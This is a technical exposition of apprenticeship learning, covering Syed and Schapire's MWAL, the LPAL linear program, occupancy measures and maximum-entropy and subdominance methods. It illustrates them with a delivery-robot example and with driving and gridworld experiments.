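Let p be the robot's weight on parcels and 1 − p its weight on clearance. The values of the four policies are 2 + 7p for A, 7 − p for B, 9 − 6p for C and 5 − p for E. In the first round p is 0.5, and B has the highest value, 6.5. B scores lower on parcels (6) than on clearance (7), so p rises. B stays the best policy until p passes 5/8, when A becomes better. A scores 9 on parcels and 2 on clearance, so choosing it lowers p until B is best again.

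A's totals differ by 7 and B's by 1 in the opposite direction, so one round of A offsets seven rounds of B. The algorithm settles into a cycle of one A and seven Bs, and the average tends to 1/8 A + 7/8 B, with feature expectations of (6.375, 6.375). This mixture is worth 6.375 for every p. No policy can guarantee more, because at p = 5/8 the best available policies, A and B, are both worth 6.375.

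For ε = 1 and no approximation errors, the theorem gives 2,808 rounds. The first round moves p from 0.5 to about 0.5001, and A first appears after about 930 rounds. The algorithm chooses A in 235 rounds in total, and the mixed policy guarantees 6.25. This is 0.12 below the optimum, well within the shortfall of 1 that the theorem allows. Halving the shortfall takes about four times as many rounds.

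The mixed policy beats B in the worst case, because B is worth only 6 when only parcels matter. But B is worth more than the mixed policy for every p below 5/8, including when the two features matter equally. A designer who thinks all values of p are about equally likely should prefer B. The max–min rule suits a designer who has no such belief, or for whom a bad outcome is much worse than a slightly disappointing one.

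A mixed policy also gives its guarantee only on average over the initial lottery. If the robot draws a policy each morning, on one day in eight it follows A all day and gets a clearance total of 2, lower than under any of the other policies. Syed notes that such behaviour is hard to describe when the component policies are very different. The value of ψ is the average of the component values, so at least one component must do as well as ψ under the true reward. For the robot, that component is B when p is below 5/8 and A when p is above 5/8, so a learner that doesn't know p can't tell which to keep. Syed proves that the last policy the algorithm computes is good enough on its own if the learner's final results on the features are all different. The robot's two totals are equal, so this result doesn't apply, and the last policy could be either A or B.

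### Why the answer depends on units

Suppose the designer doubles the numbers for parcels, perhaps by counting in half-deliveries. The totals become (18, 2) for A, (12, 7) for B, (6, 9) for C and (8, 5) for E. The best worst case is now 3/8 B + 5/8 C, which totals 8.25 on each feature. (MWAL needs features between −1 and 1, so in practice the designer would halve the clearance numbers instead, which gives the same mixture.)

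| Parcel scale | Chosen mixture | Parcels, in original units | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/8 A + 7/8 B | 6.375 | 6.375 |
| Doubled | 3/8 B + 5/8 C | 4.125 | 8.25 |

The robot delivers about a third fewer parcels on time when they are recorded with larger numbers. The larger numbers make parcels look safe, so the learner focuses on clearance. Syed asks whether a simulated car would drive faster if the designer measured its speed in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour. By the same reasoning, a learner with no demonstrator would be more likely to slow down.

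Rescaling one feature can change which policy is chosen, although rescaling the whole reward does not. The adversary compares a policy's value under one reward with its value under another, and doubling the parcel feature doubles the policy's value under the reward that counts only parcels without changing its value under the clearance reward.

With a demonstrator, the units still affect how the learner distributes its improvement over the features. But changing the units can't turn a gain on a feature into a loss, so a policy that does at least as well as the demonstrator on every feature does so in any units.

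One remedy is to rescale every feature by its own range, so that 0 is the worst attainable total and 1 the best. The robot's parcel totals run from 3 to 9 and its clearance totals from 2 to 9. On the new scale, the mixture with the best worst case is 3/17 A + 14/17 B, and doubling the parcel numbers first does not change it. However, the answer now depends on which policies are available. If the robot could also stand still, delivering nothing and keeping a clearance of 9, the parcel range would start at 0 and the best mixture would become 1/22 A + 21/22 B, even though the new policy is worse than C and the robot would never use it.

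Rescaling also requires the designer to know the ranges in advance. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains language models on pairs of objectives, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, and avoids that requirement by scoring each answer against the others in its batch. When the researchers rescaled by known ranges instead, the models achieved nearly the same trade-offs, so the batch method's advantage was that it didn't need the ranges.

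Syed found a partial protection when several policies are tied. In one of his examples, two mixed policies have the same worst case, and both are optimal by the max–min formula. The first scores a on all three features, and the second scores a, a and 2a. If the designer scales up the first two features by the same factor, the first policy's worst case stays at a because of the third feature, while the second policy's rises. The second policy is the lexicographic choice, which breaks ties in the worst result by comparing the second-worst, then the third-worst, and so on. Syed proves that a lexicographic choice remains optimal as long as the features tied for worst all undergo the same change and the others stay above them. The theorem doesn't protect the robot, because its two features are tied for worst and the designer doubled only one.

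### The driving experiment

Syed and Schapire tested MWAL against Abbeel and Ng's feature matching in their driving simulator, where a car moves through random traffic on a three-lane highway. One demonstrator always drove at top speed and didn't care about hitting other cars. Another drove slowly, aimed for other cars and went off the road on purpose.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
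|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching, from the fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast demonstrator | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching, from the bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching reproduced both demonstrators' results exactly on these measures. When it learned from the fast one, MWAL kept the speed and more than halved the collisions. Syed explains that it didn't slow down to avoid the remaining collisions because the adversary could put all its weight on speed, and any slower driver would then do worse than the demonstrator.

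The max–min formula alone doesn't explain this improvement. The demonstrator was already at top speed, so no policy could gain on that feature, and v* was zero. A perfect copy of the demonstrator, collisions included, would also have been optimal, and another method that solved the same formula could have returned it. MWAL avoided the copy because its weights get small but never reach zero. Every round therefore penalizes collisions, and the best reply never includes one that the car could avoid without losing speed or driving off-road more.

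A similar tie arises without a demonstrator. The worst-case total never depends on speed, so a careful slow driver and a careful medium-speed driver do equally well in the worst case. The medium-speed driver dominates the slow one, so the slow one is never optimal for positive weights, and MWAL chose medium speed. Syed notes that at top speed the car could not be certain of avoiding every other car.

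Under any admissible reward, the bad demonstrator's driving was about as poor as the simulator allows, so it was easy to beat. MWAL reached the same speed, and the same zero rates of collisions and off-road driving, with no demonstrator (last row) as with the bad one. On these measures the demonstrations added nothing, and the learner's good driving came from the way Syed and Schapire had coded the three features.

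## Solving the same problem as a linear program

MWAL is slow mainly because it solves a whole decision process in every round. Syed and colleagues avoid this repetition by writing the max–min problem as a single linear program, an optimization problem whose objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns. General-purpose software solves such programs quickly. The unknowns are how often the robot takes each action in each state, because a policy's feature expectations are linear in these frequencies. They are not linear in the policy's action probabilities, since changing what the robot does in one state also changes how often it reaches the others.

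### Occupancy measures

A policy's occupancy measure, x, has an entry x(s, a) for every state s and action a. The entry is the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts as γ^t. All the entries together sum to 1/(1 − γ). The feature expectations follow by multiplying and adding:

μᵢ(π) = Σ φᵢ(s, a) x(s, a), summed over all states and actions

An arbitrary table of non-negative numbers won't do as an occupancy measure, because an agent can act in a state only after reaching it. The table also has to satisfy one equation for every state s:

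Σₐ x(s, a) = d(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

The left side is the total discounted visits to s. On the right, d(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the sum over all states s′ and actions a′ counts arrivals from the previous step. These equations, together with x(s, a) ≥ 0, are the Bellman flow constraints.

Syed and colleagues prove that every x satisfying the flow constraints is the occupancy measure of a stationary policy. That policy takes action a in state s with probability

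π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b)

In a state that the policy never visits, the formula divides zero by zero, so the policy can take any action there. For the proof, they fix this policy and write down the linear equations that its occupancy measure must satisfy. Because γ is below 1, those equations have only one solution. The original x solves them, so x is the policy's occupancy measure.

Suppose the robot starts in a corridor and γ = 0.9. One policy waits in the corridor forever, which gives 10 discounted visits to "corridor, wait". Another enters a room immediately and stays there, which gives 1 visit to "corridor, enter" and 9 to the room. Choosing between the two policies with a single fair coin toss at the start gives the averages, 5, 0.5 and 4.5. These satisfy the corridor's flow equation, since 5 + 0.5 = 1 + 0.9 × 5. The stationary policy with the same occupancy measure enters the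 room with probability 0.5/5.5, or 1/11, at every step in the corridor. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities, so that the robot enters with probability 1/2, would give only about 1.8 discounted visits to the corridor instead of 5.5.

This is how Syed and colleagues convert any mixed policy into a stationary one. The feature expectations stay the same, but individual runs differ. The coin-tossing robot spends either the whole day in the corridor or almost none of it, while the stationary robot waits for a while and then goes in.

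Later researchers have used the correspondence widely. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) uses it to turn imitation into a search for a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the demonstrator's. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) presents it as a case of hidden convexity, in which a problem that is hard to optimize over policies becomes convex after a change of variables.

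### The program

Syed and colleagues named their method LPAL, for Linear Programming Apprenticeship Learning. Its unknowns are the occupancy measure x and one extra number, z.

Maximize z, subject to

1. Σ φᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) − μ_E,ᵢ ≥ z for every feature i
2. the flow equation for every state
3. x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every state and action

The first line requires the learner to gain at least z over the demonstrator on every feature. For a given x, the largest feasible z is the smallest of these gains, so the largest z over all x is v*. After solving for x, the learner divides each entry by its state's total to get a stationary policy.

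Only the first line of the program depends on the sign assumption. Under that assumption, k inequalities can replace infinitely many admissible rewards, because the worst admissible reward always puts all its weight on one feature. Ho, Gupta and Ermon point out in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) that Abbeel and Ng's ball of weights doesn't reduce to a finite list this way.

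The program is large but manageable. A grid of 128 by 128 cells with four moves has 65,536 entries of x and 16,384 flow equations, whereas the game's payoff matrix would have 4^16384 columns. LPAL needs to know the transition probabilities. If it estimates each of the demonstrator's feature expectations to within ε, the learner still gains at least v* − 2ε under every admissible reward.

For the delivery robot, the flow constraints allow exactly the feature expectations in the quadrilateral with corners A, B, C and E. Its two upper edges, from A to B and from B to C, are

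5μ₁ + 3μ₂ ≤ 51 and 2μ₁ + 3μ₂ ≤ 33

where μ₁ is the parcel total and μ₂ the clearance total. Since E is at (4, 5), the first line of the program requires μ₁ ≥ 4 + z and μ₂ ≥ 5 + z. Substituting these into the first edge gives 35 + 8z ≤ 51, and into the second, 23 + 5z ≤ 33. Both reduce to z ≤ 2. Only the point (6, 7) reaches the bound, so LPAL returns policy B with a guaranteed gain of 2.

Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. *Efficient Performance Bounds for Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2021) derives the dual of LPAL. Its unknowns are the adversary's weights and a value for each state, and the paper proves that the learner's policy is optimal under any weights that solve it. In the robot's case, the weights that solve the dual are the pairs with a parcel weight between 0.4 and 0.625,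 the range in which B is the best policy. When the demonstrator is optimal under at least one admissible reward, the dual's solutions give exactly the admissible rewards for which this is true.

### Speed

Syed and colleagues timed LPAL against three versions of MWAL on square grids, where each move had a 30% chance of sending the agent to a random cell. They divided each grid into square regions with one feature each, made a few randomly chosen regions rewarding, and used an optimal demonstrator. Every algorithm received the demonstrator's exact feature expectations. The table gives the average time in seconds, over ten runs on a desktop computer, to find a policy with at least 95% of the demonstrator's value.

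| Grid | Regions | MWAL, value iteration | MWAL, policy iteration | MWAL-Dual | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 61.37 | 35.33 | 791.61 | 8.62 |
| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 2,320.71 | 1,402.10 | 1,128.32 | 11.14 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,873.93 | 1,469.56 | 29,988.85 | 588.60 |

MWAL-Dual solves the decision process in each round as a linear program, instead of using standard methods such as value iteration or policy iteration. It averages the occupancy measures at the end, so it returns a stationary policy. It is slow on large grids, probably because it calls the linear program solver in every round.

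LPAL was about 126 times as fast as MWAL with policy iteration on the 48 × 48 grid with 2,304 regions, but only 2.5 times as fast on the largest grid. The number of features explains much of the difference. The first two versions of MWAL evaluate each new policy once per feature, so their times grow roughly in proportion to the number of regions. Each extra feature adds one inequality to LPAL's linear program. On the 48 × 48 grid, LPAL's time fell from 16.89 seconds with 256 regions to 11.14 with 2,304. Syed and colleagues suggest that more constraints can make a linear program easier to solve.

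Tests on these grids show little about the quality of the policies, though, because the regions cover the whole grid without overlapping. As with one feature per state–action pair, no policy can dominate another, so the guaranteed gain is zero in every test and the program's only solutions are policies that match the demonstrator in every region.

### Ties

LPAL did worse than MWAL in a driving simulator, where one policy can dominate another. Syed and colleagues built three demonstrators, each optimal for one of the three features from Syed and Schapire's simulator (speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road) and mediocre on the other two. They scored each demonstrator and the policies learned from it under 10,000 random weight vectors. The last three columns give the average values.

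| Demonstrator | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second | Demonstrator's value | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Fast | 1.1 | 10 | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Collision-avoiding | Slow | 0 | 10 | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Road-keeping | Slow | 1.1 | 0 | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both learners improved on all three demonstrators, but LPAL's improvement was only 28% to 39% of MWAL's. When all the weight was on the demonstrator's best feature, both learners equalled the demonstrator.

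The averages are too high for weights that sum to one. With γ = 0.9, the speed total is at most 10 and the other two are at most 5, so no policy could average more than 20/3, or about 6.7. Syed and colleagues may have drawn each weight separately between 0 and 1, which would raise the maximum average to 10. Either way, the comparison is the same as long as they treated the three features alike, because a policy's average value is then proportional to the sum of its feature totals.

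LPAL falls behind because its program has many solutions here and nothing in it favours the better ones. Kamoutsi and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator is optimal under some admissible reward, the program's optimum is zero and copying the demonstrator is one of its solutions. No policy can then gain on every feature, because it would beat the demonstrator under that reward. Each of the three drivers is optimal under an admissible reward, the one that counts only that driver's best feature.

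Suppose the robot's demonstrator reaches (9, 1) instead of (4, 5). Policy A, at (9, 2), is better because it delivers as many parcels on time and keeps further from people. But no policy delivers more than 9 on time, so z can't exceed zero. Policy A, the demonstrator's own policy and every mixture of the two therefore solve the program with z = 0. Some solvers tend to return a solution near the middle of such a set, here near (9, 1.5), which may be why LPAL gained something in the driving test, but less than it could have.

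MWAL does better here, as it did with Syed and Schapire's fast demonstrator, because its weights never reach zero. B is the best policy at first, but it delivers fewer parcels than this demonstrator, so the weight on parcels rises. Once that weight passes 5/8, A is the best policy for the rest of the run. Over the 2,808 rounds from the previous section, MWAL picks B about 104 times and A in the rest, and the average is about (8.89, 2.19). The learner finishes slightly behind the demonstrator on parcels, within the error that the theorem allows, and well ahead on clearance.

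The two methods have the same theoretical guarantee, though Syed and colleagues suspect that a stronger one could hold for MWAL. They recommend LPAL for large problems and MWAL when the demonstrator may be far from optimal. To improve LPAL, they suggest borrowing techniques for computing robust strategies in games. A simpler fix is a second linear program that holds z at its optimum and maximizes the sum of the gains. In the example this picks A, and in general no policy dominates the one it returns. But the sum depends on the units of the features, so it introduces a trade-off that the signs don't determine.

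### Larger problems

LPAL has an unknown for every state–action pair, so it can't be used for a robot with cameras or a car with hundreds of sensor readings. Ho and colleagues kept its objective but searched over the parameters of a policy, which can be a neural network. Their method repeatedly samples behaviour from the current policy, finds the reward under which that policy does worst compared with the demonstrator, and adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to earn more of that reward. When the signs are known, that reward is just the feature with the smallest gain over the demonstrator.

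Unlike LPAL, the new method's search may stop at a local optimum. Its learned policies still performed at least 98% as well as LPAL's on 64 × 64 grids with known signs. On a grid with 65,536 states, LPAL took 10 minutes on average and the new method took about 4. The demonstrators in the grid experiments were optimal, so these results don't show how the method handles ties.

For their larger experiments, Ho and colleagues dropped the sign constraints and bounded only the length of the weight vector, so the learner was again matching features. One task was to imitate aggressive, evasive and tailgating drivers from 610 sensor readings. Imitation was the right goal, since a sign constraint that penalized tailgating would have pushed the learner away from it. When imitating the tailgater, the learner averaged 97.6 km/h, compared with the human's 115.3.

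Much of the field went the same way. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), which introduced GAIL, observes that short feature lists, including LPAL's, often fail to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour unless the designer picks the features very carefully. GAIL therefore allows a much wider class of rewards. This suits a learner meant to copy, but it gives up the prior knowledge that lets a learner do better than a poor demonstrator.

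Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros have worked on both kinds of method. In *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (2021), they minimize the distance between the learner's feature expectations and the demonstrator's in a single convex program. The weights may have either sign, but they note that the same reasoning works for non-negative weights that sum to one.

*Efficient Performance Bounds*, by Kamoutsi and colleagues, keeps the sign constraints on the feature weights. The learner picks an occupancy measure, and the adversary picks the feature weights and a value for each state that penalizes violations of the flow equations. To avoid handling every state, they build both the occupancy measure and the state values from a small set of basis functions. The learner needs only a simulator that returns a next state for any state and action, and the number of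 samples required doesn't grow with the number of states.

Their performance bound still includes the guaranteed gain, so the learner can provably beat a poor demonstrator. It also includes an error that more data doesn't reduce, which depends on how well the basis functions can represent good policies and their values. The paper's experiments are preliminary and use a small problem.

More recent work mostly doesn't assume that the signs of the weights are known. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) assumes a reward linear in known features and looks for a policy that performs close to the demonstrator. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, have the same aim in environments whose transition probabilities the learner doesn't know. Their learner sees only the demonstrator's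 feature values, not its actions. They prove that it comes within ε of the demonstrator's performance with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², and that no method can improve on this rate.

Their algorithm accepts any set of bounded-length weight vectors that contains the true weights. A designer who knew the signs could supply the admissible set, but the theorem would still guarantee only that the learner is at most ε worse than the demonstrator.

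In *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization* (Junca and Leiva, 2025), the designer supplies a guess at the cost of every state–action pair instead of the signs, and the learner is penalized for moving away from that guess. In the paper's inventory problem, the true costs of ordering and holding a unit are 3 and 0.5, and the sale price is 15. The demonstrator behaved as if these were 5, 8 and 15, and so kept too little stock. With a prior guess of 4, 2 and 14, the learner estimated 3.4, 2.3 and 14.1, and its policy differed from the optimal one only at the five highest stock levels. Such a guess gives much more information than the signs, because it also includes rough sizes.

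Junca and Leiva also compared a learner restricted to non-negative weights on ordering, holding and sales with one that searched over all possible costs, using an optimal demonstrator and no prior guess. The restricted learner's weights settled faster. Both learners did about equally well on small problems, but the unrestricted learner had lower costs on larger ones. Exact solutions would have been optimal in both cases, so the difference must come from approximation error, and they suggest that the restricted set is too rigid to adapt to it.

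They also argue that, on a grid with n state–action pairs, writing the full range of costs exactly as weighted averages of fixed features would take 2^n features. If rewards only need to match up to a positive factor, 2n features are enough, one for each pair and one for its negative. However, a list with both versions of every feature contains no sign knowledge.

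## When the learner can do better than the demonstrator

MWAL and LPAL both look for the policy with the largest guaranteed gain over the demonstrator. That gain can be zero, in which case neither method guarantees more than feature matching does. Whether it is zero depends on the demonstrator, the environment and the list of features, not on the algorithm.

### The argument

Syed and Schapire's case for beating the demonstrator has three premises.

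1. The true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features.
2. No weight is negative.
3. Some policy that the learner can follow has higher feature expectations than the demonstrator's on every feature.

That policy strictly dominates the demonstrator's, so it is better under every admissible reward, by at least its smallest lead on any feature.

The assumptions that the reward is linear and that its weights have known signs are claims about what somebody wants, and they can be false, for instance if the designer has a sign wrong or if the sign changes with circumstances. Whether a better policy exists is a fact about the environment, and the learner can check it without knowing the weights by computing v* and seeing whether it is positive.

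The true reward only has to be approximately linear. If it differs from the closest admissible reward by up to ε_R in any state, MWAL's guarantee allows for this by subtracting 2ε_R/(1 − γ). The differences add up to at most ε_R/(1 − γ) over a whole run, and the guarantee subtracts twice that because they could both understate the demonstrator's value and overstate the learner's. With a v* of 2 and γ = 0.9, the robot's learner is still guaranteed to beat E if ε_R is below 0.1.

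### When the guaranteed gain is zero

The guaranteed gain is above zero exactly when the demonstrator is optimal for no admissible reward. To prove this, fix some admissible weights w and let the learner reply with the best policy for them. The learner then gains

g(w) = max over ψ of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

This is how far the demonstrator falls short of the optimum under w. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the demonstrator is optimal under w. By the minimax theorem, the adversary can choose first without changing the value of the game, so

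v* = min over admissible w of g(w)

If the demonstrator is optimal under some admissible reward, g is zero there, so v* is zero. Conversely, if v* is zero, then g equals zero at some admissible w, because g is continuous and the admissible weights form a closed and bounded set. The demonstrator is optimal under that w.

The proof also gives v* a second meaning, as the demonstrator's smallest shortfall across all admissible rewards. For E, the shortfall is 4 when only clearance counts and 5 when only parcels do. Its minimum is 2, reached when the parcel weight p is between 0.4 and 0.625, which agrees with the v* of 2 from the game and from the linear program.

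The next table repeats the exercise with each of the robot's four policies as the demonstrator. The last two columns are for a true p of 0.9, meaning the owners care mostly about punctuality, and a learner that solves the max–min problem exactly.

| Demonstrator | Optimal when p is | v* | Demonstrator's true value | Learner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625 or more | 0 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
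| B | 0.4 to 0.625 | 0 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| C | 0.4 or less | 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| E | never | 2 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

Although C is the worst demonstrator for these owners, 4.7 below the best policy, the learner can't improve on it. C is optimal for someone who cares mainly about clearance, and the sign constraints allow that preference. Any other policy delivers more parcels but keeps less distance, and the learner can't rule out that this is worse. The learner does better after watching E, which no admissible reward could justify, than after watching C, which is optimal for an admissible reward that isn't the owners'.

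Syed and colleagues describe v* as "a kind of insurance against bad experts". It protects against incompetence, such as wasted movement or collisions that gained the driver nothing, but not against a demonstrator who works efficiently towards the wrong balance of goals. Because v* is the smallest possible shortfall, it can never exceed the true one, which can be large even when v* is zero.

### Gains that nothing guarantees

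A learner can also improve on the demonstrator when v* is zero. Against the demonstrator at (9, 1) from the previous section, policy A gains 1 − p, which is positive unless p is 1. If the designer is willing to say that each feature has a weight of at least 0.1, the gain is guaranteed to be at least 0.1.

LPAL and MWAL's improvements on the three single-minded drivers in the simulator were gains of this kind, since randomly drawn weights almost never fall entirely on one feature.

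If no policy dominates the demonstrator, any change could be a gain or a loss, depending on the trade-off between features. A learner that replaces C with B gains 5p − 2, which is 2.5 when p is 0.9 and −2 when p is zero. Someone who thinks all values of p are equally likely would switch, since the average gain is 0.5, but that average comes from their belief about p, not from the signs.

### Matching exactly and matching at least

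The difference between feature matching and the max–min approach comes down to an equals sign. If the weights can have either sign, a learner that must never do worse than the demonstrator has to satisfy

μᵢ(ψ) = μ_E,ᵢ for every feature

If the weights can't be negative, only a shortfall gives the adversary something to work with, and the condition relaxes to

μᵢ(ψ) ≥ μ_E,ᵢ for every feature

This is why v* is always zero with Syed and Schapire's doubled feature list, which includes both φᵢ and −φᵢ. A learner that does at least as well as the demonstrator on both must match the demonstrator exactly on that feature.

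When the weights have a limited size, the adversary's best choice determines how much the learner can lose relative to the demonstrator, not only whether it can lose. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) states the general rule for weights that can be positive or negative. Each way of measuring the learner's distance from the demonstrator corresponds to a ball of weights, and the learner's worst loss over that ball equals the distance. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* treats the restriction to admissible weights as a second choice of reward class in the same problem. The table gives the learner's worst loss relative to E if it follows A, which differs from E by (5, −3), or B, which differs from E by (2, 2).

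| Weights the adversary may choose | Worst loss | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length at most 1, either sign | Straight-line distance | 5.83 | 2.83 |
| Absolute values summing to at most 1 | Largest difference on a feature | 5 | 2 |
| Each between −1 and 1 | Sum of the differences | 8 | 4 |
| Admissible | Largest shortfall on a feature | 3 | −2 |
| Each between 0 and 1 | Sum of the shortfalls | 3 | 0 |

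In the first three rows, B has a positive loss even though it improves on E in both respects, because the adversary can choose weights that treat improvement as bad. With admissible weights, B's worst loss is −2, which is a gain. In the last row, the adversary may set every weight to zero, so the worst loss can't fall below zero.

### Maximum entropy with inequalities

Usually many policies match the demonstrator on every feature, so a learner needs a rule to choose among them. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) choose the most random one. They measure randomness by causal entropy, the uncertainty about each action given what the agent has seen so far but not what it will see later.

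The standard way to solve such a problem is to attach a multiplier θᵢ to each constraint and add the constraints to the objective:

entropy(π) + Σ θᵢ (μᵢ(π) − μ_E,ᵢ)

For fixed θ, this is a reinforcement learning problem with the reward θ·φ and a bonus for randomness. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise identifies the multipliers as the weights of a reward function. In a single-decision problem, the agent picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. In longer problems, it applies the same formula at each step, using each action's long-run value instead of its reward. To find θ, the learner raises the weight of each feature on which it scores below the demonstrator and lowers the weight of each feature on which it scores above.

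These weights can become negative. Requiring the learner to do at least as well as the demonstrator on each feature, instead of matching it exactly, prevents this because the multiplier of an inequality constraint can't be below zero. The updates are the same, except that a weight that reaches zero stays there until the learner falls behind on that feature. At the solution, any feature on which the learner exceeds the demonstrator has zero weight.

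Suppose the robot's demonstrator averages (5, 5), and the robot chooses at random each morning among A, B, C and E. To match the demonstrator exactly, the maximum-entropy robot needs weights of about −0.56 on both features. It then follows E 62% of the time and B only 7%, because B is too good for an exact match. With inequality constraints, both weights are zero, so the robot chooses each policy a quarter of the time. This averages (5.5, 5.75), which satisfies the constraints, and no other distribution is more random.

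The second robot beats the demonstrator on both features, but its guaranteed gain is only 0.5, while the mixture at (6.375, 6.375) would guarantee 1.375. Inequality constraints prevent a loss, and the entropy objective does not reward a gain. To guarantee more, the designer could require a margin above the demonstrator on every feature. A margin of 1.375 would leave that mixture as the only feasible choice.

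*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses inequalities in a related problem, where the learner knows the reward but not the rules the demonstrators obeyed, such as places they avoided. The learner maximizes reward and entropy subject to an inequality version of feature matching with a fixed allowance, and the non-negative multipliers become the penalties for breaking the unknown rules.

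Even exact matching can lead to a better policy if the demonstrator's faults are random. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey recorded five attempts to hover a simulated helicopter, made by an optimal controller with noise added to its actions. They fitted weights to these flights by maximum causal entropy, then used the optimal controller for those weights, without randomness. The costs are quadratic, meaning that they add up squares and products of quantities such as position and velocity. They found that the new controller is always at least as good as the demonstrations under the original cost, and it was better in their test.

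The reason is similar to the dominance argument. In a linear system with quadratic costs, the fitted random policy takes the optimal controller's action plus noise. On average, noise can only add to squared deviations, so removing it lowers the cost under every quadratic cost that is never negative. This depends on the sign assumption that costs are never negative, because without it the pilot could have wanted the wobble.

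### Beating each demonstration

So far the learner has compared itself with the demonstrator's average. But people's performance varies, and their priorities may too. Suppose the robot's demonstrator follows A on a day when only punctuality matters and C on a day when only clearance does, scoring 9 each day. Their average is (6, 5.5), and the max–min learner's mixture, at about (6.56, 6.06), beats it by a guaranteed 0.56 for any fixed weights. But when the weights change between days, the learner scores 6.56 on the first day and 6.06 on the second, both below the demonstrator's 9.

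In *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) compare the learner with each demonstration separately. If the learner's behaviour dominates a demonstration, it is at least as good under the weights behind that demonstration, even if other demonstrations had different weights. This requires only that no weight is negative. They call behaviour γ-superhuman if it dominates at least a fraction γ of human demonstrations.

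Often no behaviour dominates all the demonstrations, as with A and C, so they minimize a measure of failure instead. Their features are costs, where less is better. With the features recoded so that more is better, the subdominance of behaviour ξ relative to a demonstration ξ′ is

subdom(ξ, ξ′) = Σ max(0, αᵢ(fᵢ(ξ′) − fᵢ(ξ)) + 1), summed over the features

Here fᵢ is the total of feature i, and αᵢ is a positive number that sets how sensitive the measure is to that feature. A feature adds nothing once the learner beats the demonstrator on it by at least 1/αᵢ. Without this margin, the measure is the sum of the learner's shortfalls, each multiplied by its αᵢ. Ziebart and colleagues prove that this sum is the learner's worst loss when each weight lies between 0 and αᵢ.

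They also relate this to imitation. Without the margin, the sum of the absolute differences between two behaviours equals the learner's net gain plus twice its subdominance. For A against E, that is 8 = 2 + 2 × 3. A method that minimizes this distance penalizes the net gain of 2 as well as the shortfall, while subdominance counts only the shortfall.

With α = 1, the total subdominance relative to one day of A and one of C is 10 for A, 9 for C and 7 for B, and no mixture does better than B. If the demonstrator adds a day of E, B's total stays at 7 because B beats E by more than the margin on both features. B would still be the best choice after a hundred such days, whereas feature matching would follow the demonstrator's average down towards E.

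The algorithm learns a set of non-negative weights and acts optimally for them. It repeatedly finds the demonstrations that the current behaviour fails to beat by the margin on some feature, and multiplies that feature's weight by a factor above one. MWAL's updates have much the same effect. The demonstrations that still affect the result are called support vectors, as in support vector machines. The learner dominates all the other demonstrations, and dropping any one of them from the training set wouldn't change the result. This also bounds performance on new demonstrations. For example, if 30% of the training demonstrations are support vectors, the learner dominates at least 70% of new ones on average.

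Ziebart and colleagues tested the learner on recordings of 20 people, each moving a mouse cursor to 300 circular targets. The six features were the summed squares of position, velocity and acceleration, both along the line to the target and across it. After training on 200 tasks, the learner dominated 78% of the demonstrations in the other 100. The optimal movement for the weights learned by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning dominated 50%. Removing the slowest training demonstrations raised this to as much as 72%.

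The cleaning had the opposite effect on subdominance minimization, which lost some of its support vectors. Once at least 70% of the training data was removed, the maximum-entropy method did better on the uncleaned test set. Discarding poor demonstrations by hand is therefore a workable alternative when a single signal, such as completion time, identifies them, though it never reached 78% here. "Superhuman" means only better on these six features. The task is a favourable setting because its dynamics are known and deterministic and its cost function is easy to optimize.

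### Acceptable instead of optimal

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural-network policies. It starts from Herbert Simon's (1956) theory of satisficing, which holds that people facing hard decisions settle for something acceptable instead of looking for the best. For example, a novice may be content with a slow, jerky lunar landing that doesn't end in a crash.

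Shah and colleagues represent what a demonstrator will accept as a set of aspirations. Each aspiration consists of weights w, a threshold ν and a stretch of time, and behaviour meets it by costing less than ν over that stretch under w. The set may differ between demonstrations, as people tire or improve. The learner doesn't estimate the set, and doesn't need to, because the demonstrator presumably found the demonstration acceptable. Behaviour that dominates the demonstration costs no more under any non-negative weights, so it meets every aspiration that the demonstration met. Shah and colleagues prove this for aspirations about whole trajectories. Their result covers linear costs and, more generally, sums of increasing functions of the feature totals.

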